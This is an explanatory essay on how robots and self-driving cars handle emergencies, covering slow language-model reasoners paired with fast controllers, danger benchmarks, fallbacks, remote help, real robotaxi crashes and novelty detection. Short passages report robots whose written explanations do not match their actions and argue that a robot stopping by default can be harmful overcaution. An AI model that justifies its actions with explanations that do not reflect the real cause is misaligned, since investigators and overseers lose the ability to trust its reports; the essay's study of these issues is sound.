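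2. The system compares this vector with vectors from earlier, uneventful flights. If even the most similar ones differ too much, it raises an alarm.
3. A larger language model then reads a description of the scene and decides whether the drone should carry on or take a fallback, such as landing in a field.
4. Until the answer arrives, the drone flies only where it can still reach each fallback on offer.

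The fourth step buys the time to think. The controller plans a separate path to each fallback, but it requires all these paths to begin with the same commands. If *u*ᵢ(*t*) is the command at time *t* on the path to fallback *i*, then for any two fallbacks *i* and *j*:

*u*ᵢ(*t*) = *u*ⱼ(*t*) for all *t* < *K*

*K* is the longest time the language model should need. The paths separate only after *K*, so the drone can wait without losing any of these fallbacks. In practice, it slows down and descends.

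A car could do the same. Suppose a power cable has fallen across its lane, 40 m ahead, and a language model needs 3.1 s to decide whether the car should stop or drive round it. If the car continues at a steady 13.4 m/s, it will be too close to stop after about 2.1 s. If it instead brakes gently from the start, at 3 m/s², it will still be 13 m from the cable and moving at only 4.1 m/s when the model finishes, so it can either stop or drive round the cable.

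Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which something dangerous appeared, and allowed 1.5 s for the language model to answer. With their planner, the drone reached the fallback chosen by the model in every flight. A planner that kept fallbacks within reach but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after the model answered succeeded in 15%. Both kept the drone flying towards its destination while the model was working, so by the time the answer arrived, the drone often could no longer reach the fallback.

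On a real drone, finding the objects and computing the vector took 53 ms. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran on a remote server and took 3.1 s on average. Sinha and colleagues set *K* to 4.3 s, which covered 95% of 500 trial requests, and limited the drone to 1 m/s. When another drone occupied its landing site, the drone flew to a spare site, and when both sites were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the alarm. The drone slowed down until the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, then landed as planned.

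Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will reach the chosen fallback if the answer arrives within *K*, but not that the choice will be right. In a test with written descriptions of scenes around an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 65% when it had to answer immediately. This is a good reason to give the model time to reason. But GPT-4 took 18.9 s on average to reason about a scene, so the real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the same test, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of the dangerous anomalies and treated 28% of the harmless ones as dangerous.

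The controller also limits what the language model can choose. One version of the simulation had four landing areas. The controller kept at least two within reach and picked the combination that let the drone make the most progress towards its destination. If people were standing in every area it had kept, the language model could not send the drone to another, because the controller had already given up the others to save time. Engineers could correct this by making the controller account for the risk to people when it selects which landing areas to keep within reach.

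### Thinking before the alarm

Four seconds is still a long time for a fast robot. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a system, FORTRESS, that does its slow reasoning before an emergency. "Out-of-distribution" situations differ greatly from those in a robot's training data. FORTRESS also finds its own landing sites and checks the route to them, whereas AESOP relies on sites that engineers specified.

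During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs". A second model lists dangers that might arise in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS then measures how close in meaning each danger is to descriptions of scenes that the robot has handled safely, and uses these distances to set a threshold for that danger. In an emergency, it treats a place *x* as unsafe because of a danger φ if:

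*d*(*x*, φ) < Δ(φ)

Here *d* is the distance in meaning between the danger and the objects near *x*, and Δ(φ) is the threshold. A person and a ladder may each be harmless, but "person on a ladder" is close in meaning to "worker injury", so the robot keeps away.

This method can cover some dangers that no engineer listed. When Ganai and colleagues asked a language model for 50 dangers that a drone might meet in a city, its answers included "Power Line Nearby" and "High Voltage Lines", although the request did not mention electricity. A car with a list like this would have some protection against the fallen cable if its camera software recognised the cable.

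Looking for landing sites took 5.8 s on the real drone, and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model, but the drone did both in advance. In the emergency it needed 0.011 s to check for danger and 1.28 s on average to plan a path. In simulation, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP sometimes flew close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another planner, which kept 4 m away from every object, often found no path.

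The prepared check was also more accurate overall than asking a reasoning model on the spot, but it missed more dangers. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of the check recognised 82% of the dangerous scenes and 98% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini recognised every dangerous scene but only 70% of the safe ones. Ganai and colleagues averaged the two percentages, which gives missed dangers and false alarms equal weight. If missing a danger could kill somebody, engineers might prefer o4-mini whenever the robot has a few seconds to spare.

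FORTRESS avoids dilemmas rather than resolving them. It looks for a path that stays clear of every danger, and if there isn't one, it tries another landing site. In the simulations, it failed when every roof was unsafe. It has no way to compare harms then, because it measures how far a scene is in meaning from "near human", not how badly anyone would be hurt. Ganai and colleagues list moving obstacles and fallback sites in moving traffic as future work, and a car would have to deal with both.

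### When the answer comes too late

The table shows how far the car would travel, at 13.4 m/s, during the delays that the AESOP and FORTRESS teams measured.

| Task | Average time | Distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared danger check | 0.011 s | 0.15 m | Ganai and colleagues |
| Check for an unusual scene | 0.053 s | 0.7 m | Sinha and colleagues |
| GPT-4o judging whether a scene is safe | 0.49 s | 6.6 m | Ganai and colleagues |
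| Planning a path to a fallback | 1.28 s | 17 m | Ganai and colleagues |
| o4-mini judging whether a scene is safe | 2.68 s | 36 m | Ganai and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo choosing a fallback | 3.1 s | 42 m | Sinha and colleagues |
| GPT-4 reasoning about a scene | 18.9 s | 253 m | Sinha and colleagues |

Only the two quick checks fit into the car's 0.13 s. GPT-4o would answer within 0.65 s, but it judged 77% of the safe road scenes to be dangerous. Gentle braking does not gain enough time when the boy is only 20 m away. The car has to brake as hard as it can, and it will have stopped or hit him within 1.7 s, before a model that needs 3 s can answer.

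Defenders of the two-speed design can reply that the slow part should not have this job. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots, combines reasoning about safety before the robot acts with separate low-level systems that prevent collisions. On this view, the slow part helps only before an emergency like the boy's, by making the car slow down near a school, or after one, by improving the car's reaction to the next child. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves the choice between the boy and the person in the parked car to the fast part.

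Engineers can also overlook late answers if they measure only whether a robot reaches its destination. In Xu and colleagues' simulation of crowded streets, the robot arrived in 91.3% of runs when the world stopped during each decision and in 94.1% when it kept moving, but there were about twelve times as many collisions when the world kept moving. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which reviews tests for robots controlled by AI models, reports that researchers still have no benchmark that times a complete safety response on real robots.

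### Whether the reasoner recognises danger

A fast reaction that gives a slower reasoner time to think is worthwhile only if the reasoner's judgement is good. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the judgement of AI models with ASIMOV-2.0, a set of questions that Google DeepMind based partly on hospital injury reports. In one example, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

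The three leading models at the time identified the likely injury from written descriptions in 92.3% of cases on average. They were less reliable about what to do, and the top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. They also did worse on video than on text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, likewise treats text-only tests as a limited guide, because a single action by a real robot can immediately change the risks around it.

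In another ASIMOV test, models watched short generated videos of accidents and had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 s on average, more than the 0.65 s that the car has. Its answer was within half a second of the correct one in 56% of the videos. A robot that estimates the deadline too early loses some time to reason, but one that estimates it too late may lose the chance to help. A robot that relied on such an estimate should therefore act well before the estimated deadline.

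The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture, for example by pointing only to objects its gripper could hold safely. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More reasoning generally reduced the errors but takes time, and the smaller, faster models generally did worse. But engineers may not always have to choose between speed and accuracy. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples of orderly reasoning about such limits. It then broke them less often than any other model, and its reasoning was half as long.

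Newer models still make basic mistakes. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them as robot controllers. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The paper adds three safety checks to prevent such mistakes, but they share one safety policy with the planner, so a danger that the policy omits could get past all of them. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), four of six models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object with robot arms. Refusing an obviously harmful order is easier than noticing that a harmless one, such as fetching milk, has become dangerous partway through.

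Google DeepMind's newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to how two-speed robots work. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a robot in which a reasoning model plans the task and a second model turns images and instructions into movements. The test measures whether the reasoning model blocks unsafe actions by the second model and asks for human help when it is unsure. Parada reports no scores. As *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out, the test lacks timed faults and sudden disturbances, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning model would step in soon enough.

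### What the fast part has learned

The fast part acts first and decides when to call on the slow part, so faults in its training can affect both parts. AESOP treats a scene as normal if it resembles scenes from earlier flights. If the drone has often flown close to people without hitting anyone, flying close to people raises no alarm, and the language model never examines the scene. In Kuipers's design, a case that somebody wrongly labelled "good" would lead the robot to repeat a harmful action, and copying the case to other robots would spread the mistake.

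Kuipers answers that the slower review corrects such mistakes over time. But this works only if the review detects the harm, and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner could not detect that the cat was hurt. A person or a vision-language model could review the video and add what the robot missed, and there is usually time for that after an accident.

Correcting the fast part can also make it worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn from the language model's verdicts, so that a harmless object sets off the alarm only once. This would avoid many needless delays. But GPT-4 classified 11% of the dangerous anomalies as harmless even when it reasoned at length, and a robot that learned from those verdicts would no longer raise the alarm when it met the same danger again. Having a person confirm a verdict before the robot learns from it would be safer.

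### Explanations that do not match actions

Language models can explain a robot's decisions in words, which could help accident investigators, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the action. Kuipers based an earlier version of the design on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people mostly use moral reasoning to justify their immediate reactions and seldom to revise them. A robot built this way might swerve because the scene resembled a stored case, then give a plausible argument for it. Kuipers values such justifications because other members of a community can learn from them and judge whom to trust, but they could mislead an investigator about why the robot swerved.

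A robot's action can contradict its reasoning even when the reasoning comes first. In one of the tests by Jindal and colleagues, a robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the model has to point to objects that the robot may touch. The model correctly reasoned that the robot must avoid a smoking rope, then pointed to the rope because it had misread the request as asking for the forbidden objects. The written reasoning made this mistake easy to find, and a program that compared the final answer with the model's list of forbidden objects could have stopped it. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failures, cites work by Yilin Wu and colleagues on checking during operation whether a robot's actions match its reasoning.

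A record of the calculation is more reliable than an explanation in words. When FORTRESS rejects a landing site, it can log the danger that its planner used to rule out the path, so the entry matches the action. An investigator can learn from the entry that the drone avoided a roof because of "high temperature", but not whether the roof was actually hot.

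## The view that a robot should stop, hand over or stay out

The designs described so far are meant to make a robot better at choosing between harms, while safety engineers usually try to make such choices rare. They limit where the robot operates, have it slow down early, and give it a fallback, such as stopping or calling a person, for when normal decision-making fails. The robot then relies less often on moral calculations that nobody had time to check.

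Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, argue that the debate about trolley problems distracts from decisions cars make all day, such as how closely to follow another vehicle and when to give way to a pedestrian. They therefore trained a simulated car to keep the risk to everyone low throughout a drive. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic data, so they made the car practise on those more often.

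### Slowing down before anyone appears

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as particular streets, speeds and kinds of weather. California's motor vehicle department publishes a description of each company's domain (Waymo, 2026). A company could exclude the streets around schools at drop-off time, though families there would lose the service.

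Within the domain, the main precaution is speed. If a child could appear at a distance *d*, and the brakes grip *r* seconds later and slow the car by 8 m/s every second, the highest speed *v* from which it can stop in time satisfies:

*rv* + *v*²/16 = *d*

The table gives this speed for the 0.65 s budget and for a delay of 1.04 s. In the vehicle that He and Shi timed, one decision in a hundred took longer than 1.04 s.

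| Nearest place a child could appear | Highest speed with a 0.65 s delay | Highest speed with a 1.04 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 11.4 m/s (26 mph) |
| 10 m | 8.5 m/s (19 mph) | 6.8 m/s (15 mph) |
| 5 m | 5.1 m/s (12 mph) | 3.9 m/s (9 mph) |

Driving past 100 m of parked cars at 19 mph instead of 30 mph takes about four seconds longer. At the lower speed, the car can stop for a boy who runs out 10 m ahead, so it never has to weigh his safety against that of the person in the parked car. This is well worth the delay, and deciding to slow down takes almost no computing time.

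The Santa Monica collision of January 2026 supports the case for braking early, but also raises the question of how early. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit the girl. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so braking removed at least 87% of it, and the car did not need to compare any harms to do this. A car travelling just under 16 mph could have stopped in time by braking equally hard from the same point, since 17² − 6² = 253, which is just under 16². This is only a rough guide, because a slower car would have reached that point later, when the girl was somewhere else.

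NHTSA listed other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the scene, all reasons to slow down. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so Waymo could have prevented the encounter by not serving that street at that hour. A single collision does not show how often Waymo's cars pass schools too fast, or how often their braking prevents collisions, which then go unreported.

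### Planning for what might happen

Slowing down for a child who may not be there is a simple form of contingency planning. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the subject. It defines a contingency as a "known unknown", a kind of event that engineers know about without knowing whether or when it will happen. Examples are a failed sensor, a sudden loss of grip or a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction.

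A reactive planner waits until the car detects the event, then switches to a prepared response. A proactive planner prepares for several outcomes before it is clear which will occur, as AESOP's drone did by keeping several landing sites within reach. If a van hides part of a pedestrian crossing, for example, the car eases off the accelerator and waits until its sensors have a view past the van before deciding whether to stop.

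Reactive planning fails if an event leaves too little time to respond. Zheng and colleagues use the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no action can prevent a failure. At 13.4 m/s, a car that cannot steer aside is in such a state whenever the boy is less than 11.2 m ahead. A proactive planner tries to keep the car out of these states.

Planning for every combination of events brings back exponential growth, so planners consider only a few possibilities or assume the worst. If any gap between parked cars might hide a child, the worst case is easy to handle, because a car that can stop before the nearest gap can also stop before the others. Some planners place an imaginary obstacle in each area hidden from the sensors. The car does not have to know whether the obstacle is a child, a dog or something that no engineer listed. But this method does not help with an unrecognised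 danger in full view, such as the fallen cable.

Assuming the worst everywhere can also stop a robot from moving. On a crowded street, anyone on the pavement might step into the road, so a sufficiently cautious car would never set off. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot problem". Zheng and colleagues also found that engineers can often prove a planner handles physical hazards safely, if its assumptions hold. Engineers mostly have to rely on tests for unfamiliar scenes where the danger depends on what the objects are.

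### When the safe state is not safe

If a car cannot continue its journey, engineers want it to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop at the side of the road. The movement that takes it there is a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Zheng and colleagues define a valid fallback mathematically. If *x*(*t*) is the car's state at time *t*, *S* is the set of safe states and *M* is the set of minimal-risk states within *S*, then for some finite time *K*:

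*x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *K*, and *x*(*t*) ∈ *M* for all *t* ≥ *K*

The car must stay safe on the way and after it arrives. But it can only check this against its own model of the scene, and a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when that model is wrong.

A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigations Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 s after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

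According to Cruise, the car misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Its model contained no person under the car, so the system treated pulling over as safe. Pulling over might have been sensible if nobody had been under the car, because a car that stays in a traffic lane at night may be hit from behind.

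The car slowed to a stop because the woman's body made a wheel slip and the car detected a fault in its own movement. It never detected that somebody was trapped. Without this cruder check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving.

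Koopman reports that the technical investigation found that the car could have avoided the first impact by braking as soon as the woman entered its lane, 0.78 s beforehand. Cruise described that impact as unavoidable. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. Nearly five seconds before the impact, it had predicted paths for the woman and the other vehicle that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. Earlier caution might have made the fallback unnecessary.

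The crash shows that pulling over can be disastrous, but not that it usually is. To judge pulling over as a general policy, engineers would have to know how many second collisions it prevents, which they cannot learn from one crash.

### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog.

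According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. The car continued by itself after more than 96% of these stops.

Staffing that is adequate on a normal day can fall short when many cars need help for the same reason. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If each request took 30 s, they could answer 140 a minute. If each of the 829 cars in one city asked for help once every five minutes, about 166 requests would arrive per minute and the queue would grow by about 26 a minute, even if no car in any other city needed help.

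The delays affected people who had never ordered a Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. One emergency dispatch employee spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move its cars, while the city counted at least four.

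Withdrawing the cars took time too. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 pm. A company can keep its cars out of an area it knows to be dangerous, but cars that are already there when the danger arises still have to get out.

Waiting for confirmation at a junction is a reasonable fallback for one car on a normal evening, but it can block a city when hundreds of cars do it. The city acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, and it did not report whether the delay harmed the patient. Nobody knows how many collisions the confirmations prevented. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there request confirmation less often. This should reduce the queues, but the cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check.

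The two San Francisco cases call for opposite fixes, and tuning the fallback to prevent one failure makes the other more likely unless the car can detect which situation it is in. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. Waymo's cars blocked the road while they waited for permission. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says that regulators should now demand some proof that the companies could handle an earthquake.

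### Whether a person can take over in time

Waymo's remote agents answer questions from the cars but do not drive them, and a car can reject their advice. Suppose a remote agent could brake for the boy and was already watching. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay as 0.15 s for agents in the US and 0.25 s for those abroad, so sending the image and returning the command would take 0.3 to 0.5 s. A typical driver's reaction adds 0.6 to 0.7 s, for a total of 0.9 to 1.2 s. The car would hit the boy at 16 to 24 mph.

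Other companies' links can be slower. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays from 0.1 s to at least 0.3 s, based on answers from seven companies. May Mobility reported a worst case of 0.5 s. At that delay, a round trip would take 1 s, which exceeds the 0.65 s budget even without the agent's reaction time.

A person in the driver's seat has no such link delay, but may have to look up from a phone, understand the situation and take the wheel. In reviews of driving experiments, drivers took over an average of just under 3 s after a warning. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 s.

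| Who takes over | Time | Distance at 13.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Remote agent who is already watching | 0.9 to 1.2 s | 12 to 16 m |
| Person on board, after a warning | just under 3 s on average | about 40 m |
| Remote staff who first have to connect, as in the Cruise crash | up to 5 s | up to 67 m |

None of them could stop the car before it reached the boy. A safety driver who watches the road continuously could react about as fast as any other driver, and Koopman thinks such a driver could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. But the company would need a driver in every car.

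People can also give the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent, although every company in the office's survey had said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

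Handing over therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to drive round a fallen cable after the car has stopped in front of it. In the emergency with the boy, the car has to rely on its default.

### The harm of doing nothing

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling beside a canal when somebody falls in. The robot has no instructions for this, so it stops and calls its operator. It has injured nobody and has worked as its engineers intended, but the person may drown before the operator answers. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that somebody who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. If the robot could push a float into the water with similarly little harm, stopping does not seem to be the safe choice.

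Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids robots to let people come to harm through inaction, and he explored the difficulty of this clause in his 1947 story *Little Lost Robot*. Workers in the story are briefly exposed to radiation that would not hurt them, but robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots. The company removes the clause from some of its robots. A psychologist who studies robots then points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

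Defenders of the cautious approach can accept that it will miss some rescues. A robot that always stops is predictable, so firefighters and passers-by can work around it. One that decides for itself when to intervene might drag a healthy swimmer out of the canal or knock a rescuer into it. Responsibility is also clearer if the robot follows a simple rule, because the company answers for the rule and for having enough staff to take the call.

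Whether a robot should stop, even though it will miss some rescues, depends on how often it would get things wrong. In an invented example, a fleet meets 1,000 apparent emergencies and would save 20 lives by intervening every time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of seriously injuring somebody, the fleet would cause about 10 serious injuries, and most people would probably want it to intervene. If the chance is 10%, it would cause about 100, and the case for stopping is much stronger. That case therefore weakens as robots get better at rescues.

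Clear responsibility is also of little use if nobody answers the phone. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager took "full responsibility" for the communication gaps during the power cut, but this did not help the dispatcher who was left on hold. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

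Even a cautious robot can offer help that is very unlikely to do harm, like the shouting and waving in the runaway train example. A robot beside a canal can light up the water or call the emergency services. It could call within seconds if it can tell a drowning person from a swimmer. After the Santa Monica collision, a remote agent called 911, according to the NTSB. A bystander made the call after the Cruise crash, and Koopman found no sign that the company or its contractors had contacted the emergency dispatchers.

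## Whether a robot can tell that a situation is new and morally serious

A robot beside a canal will call the emergency services only if it recognises that somebody is drowning. Most of the designs described so far need such a trigger. A planner replans when something shows that the old plan has failed, a slow reasoner starts after an alarm, and a car requests human help when it detects that it cannot cope. A stored table needs no trigger, but it gives no warning when its answer does not fit the situation. Replanning, slower reasoning and fallbacks can therefore help in unforeseen emergencies only if robots can tell when to use them. Scheutz noted that a machine's first problem is recognising a morally charged situation.

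To respond well, the robot has to notice that something is unfamiliar, recognize that somebody may get hurt, and act on both. It can do one of these and fail at another. The keyboard that set off the alarm on Sinha and colleagues' drone was unfamiliar but harmless. A child running into the road is in serious danger, but designers of self-driving cars have anticipated that situation. In one of Scheutz's examples, a warehouse robot stops suddenly when it detects a worker nearby, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. The robot doesn't register that stopping can hurt somebody, and a novelty detector would probably not help, because the robot has encountered people many times and its obstacle avoidance works as designed.

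### Three ways to detect novelty

A robot can detect a new situation by comparing what happens with what it predicted. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Monopoly. The fine to leave jail is usually 50, so when a player with 500 in cash pays it, the program expects the player to have 450 left. If the player has 477, the rules must have changed, and the program works out that the fine is now 23.

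*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) applies the idea to whole sequences of events. Its agent, HYDRA, simulates its plan, carries it out and calculates an inconsistency score over the *n* states it observed:

*C* = (1/*n*) × Σ γⁱ × (distance between observed state *i* and predicted state *i*)

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later states less weight, because small errors build up over time. HYDRA flags possible novelty if *C* exceeds a threshold that its designers set by hand for each game, or if it detects an object that it cannot classify with confidence.

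This method can't detect anything until a prediction fails. Suppose the car predicts that braking will slow it by 8 m/s every second, but ice reduces this to 2 m/s. After 0.1 s of braking, it is travelling at 13.2 m/s instead of the predicted 12.6 m/s. It can detect the ice from this difference, but only because it has already braked. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) waits until the same rule has failed twice in a row, and there may not be time for that in an emergency. A fallen cable that lies still might not violate any prediction until the car touches it.

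A robot can also measure how far a scene is from its training data, as Sinha and colleagues' drone did. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features usually vary together. If *f* is the row of numbers that describes the present scene, μ is the average row in the training data and Σ is the matrix of the features' variances and covariances, then:

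*D*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

Suppose the only features are the speed of the traffic and the gap between vehicles, with a correlation of 0.9 because fast traffic usually keeps larger gaps. If both are two standard deviations above average, *D*² is 4.2. If the speed is two standard deviations above average and the gap is two below, *D*² is 80. Each measurement is equally unusual in both cases, but fast traffic with small gaps is a much stranger combination.

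Seligmann and colleagues warn that detecting novelty is not enough, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in one that looks normal. They therefore added a check for plans that keep changing from one moment to the next. They tested the two checks together on robot arms, using a score that reaches 1 when a detector finds every failure without a false alarm. The combined detector scored 1.00 on a kitchen task with one control model, but only 0.63 on a task with cups and another model.

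A robot can instead use a vision-language model to assess the scene. Unlike a distance, the model's output can include a reason. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), such models raised many false alarms when they assessed a robot's progress from a single image. One classified a run as a failure only because the 30 seconds allowed had passed. Using video instead reduced the false alarms considerably. Combined with a check for erratic movement, a vision-language model detected every failure in one set of tests, with false alarms in 13% of the successful runs.

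### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if new situations are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a new situation, and a detector catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. In a million decisions, 100 situations are new and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary situations. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are correct, or about one in 100.

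The table shows how much better the detector would have to be, assuming it still catches 99% of new situations and the car makes ten decisions per second.

| Ordinary situations wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are correct | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 9% | 100 seconds |
| 0.01% | 50% | 17 minutes |
| 0.001% | 91% | 2.8 hours |

The car could wait for two alarms in a row. If errors in successive images were independent, this would reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and still catch 98% of the new situations. But an odd shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause another in the next image. Waiting for that image also uses 0.1 s of the car's 0.65 s.

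Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how the robot responds. Under the earlier scores, the car loses 1 point for an emergency stop and 1,000 for a serious injury. If it stopped at every one of the 10,098 alarms, it would lose 10,098 points, so it would have to prevent 11 serious injuries to make up for the stops, or about one for every nine new situations it catches. Nobody would ride in a car that made an emergency stop every ten seconds, and the cars behind might hit it. If the car only eased off the accelerator, each false alarm would do far less harm and the car would have more time to examine the situation. A sensible design would therefore respond gently to weak alarms and brake hard only for strong ones.

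Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this trade-off for simulated robot arms. They restored the robot to earlier moments in its attempts and tried different responses from each, 128,340 times in all. For a robot that stops and starts again after an alarm, they calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which this still pays. If *p* is the share of attempts that would fail, it is:

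*f*\* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (average saving per failure ÷ cost of a false alarm)

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real detector, set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, did do worse. When failures are rare, the limit falls roughly in proportion to the failure rate. In one of the main tests, 66 of 481 attempts failed. If only one in 10,000 did, the robot could tolerate just a few false alarms per 100,000 attempts. The limit is based on lost time rather than injuries, so a robot that could save a life by stopping should tolerate many more false alarms.

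The same alarm can also be more useful if the robot has a better way to respond to it. In that test, 14 of the 66 failed attempts contained a moment from which the robot could probably have succeeded by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a prepared recovery movement, such as releasing the object and drawing back its arm.

### Novelty in games

The largest effort to test robots and other agents on novelty was SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had often designed both the agent and the surprises that tested it, so the surprises were not truly unforeseen. In SAIL-ON, ten teams built agents and six separate teams evaluated them. The evaluators altered games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds partway through a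 series, and kept the changes secret from the builders. They recorded whether each agent noticed, how soon, and how well it played afterwards.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an early evaluation of a Monopoly agent. The agent detected about 90% of the easy changes to attributes such as rents, but only 32% of the harder changes to the layout of the board. In the hardest of the layout tests, it still won 82% of its games, compared with 76% before any change. When the evaluators added difficult new kinds of objects or actions, it detected 48% of them but won only 29% of its games.

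Two years later, Thai and colleagues, a team that again included Scheutz, reported much better detection. Their agent faced more than 60 changes in at least 600 tournaments. It detected every change without a false alarm in eight of nine categories. It detected 80% of the changes in the ninth category, which covered difficult changes to how properties relate to one another. It missed the rest because some changes show up only after a particular move. For example, a player who never owns all the green properties can't detect a new rule about building on them.

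These results show that detection can be very reliable when the robot has an accurate model and exact data. The Monopoly software gives the agent each player's cash balance, while a car has to interpret camera images. Results from games with simulated physics are less encouraging. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests in the style of Angry Birds, found that agents were still far from detecting novelty as well as people.

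Holder and colleagues concluded that reacting well to a change does not directly depend on detecting it accurately, since some agents coped because their method did not rely on whatever had changed. This supports the case for robust defaults, such as slowing down wherever the car's view is blocked. But SAIL-ON's agents could play many games after a change, so they could lose a few while they adapted, whereas the car meets the boy only once. The car's problem is also morally harder than a change to the rent in Monopoly, because the boy could be injured.

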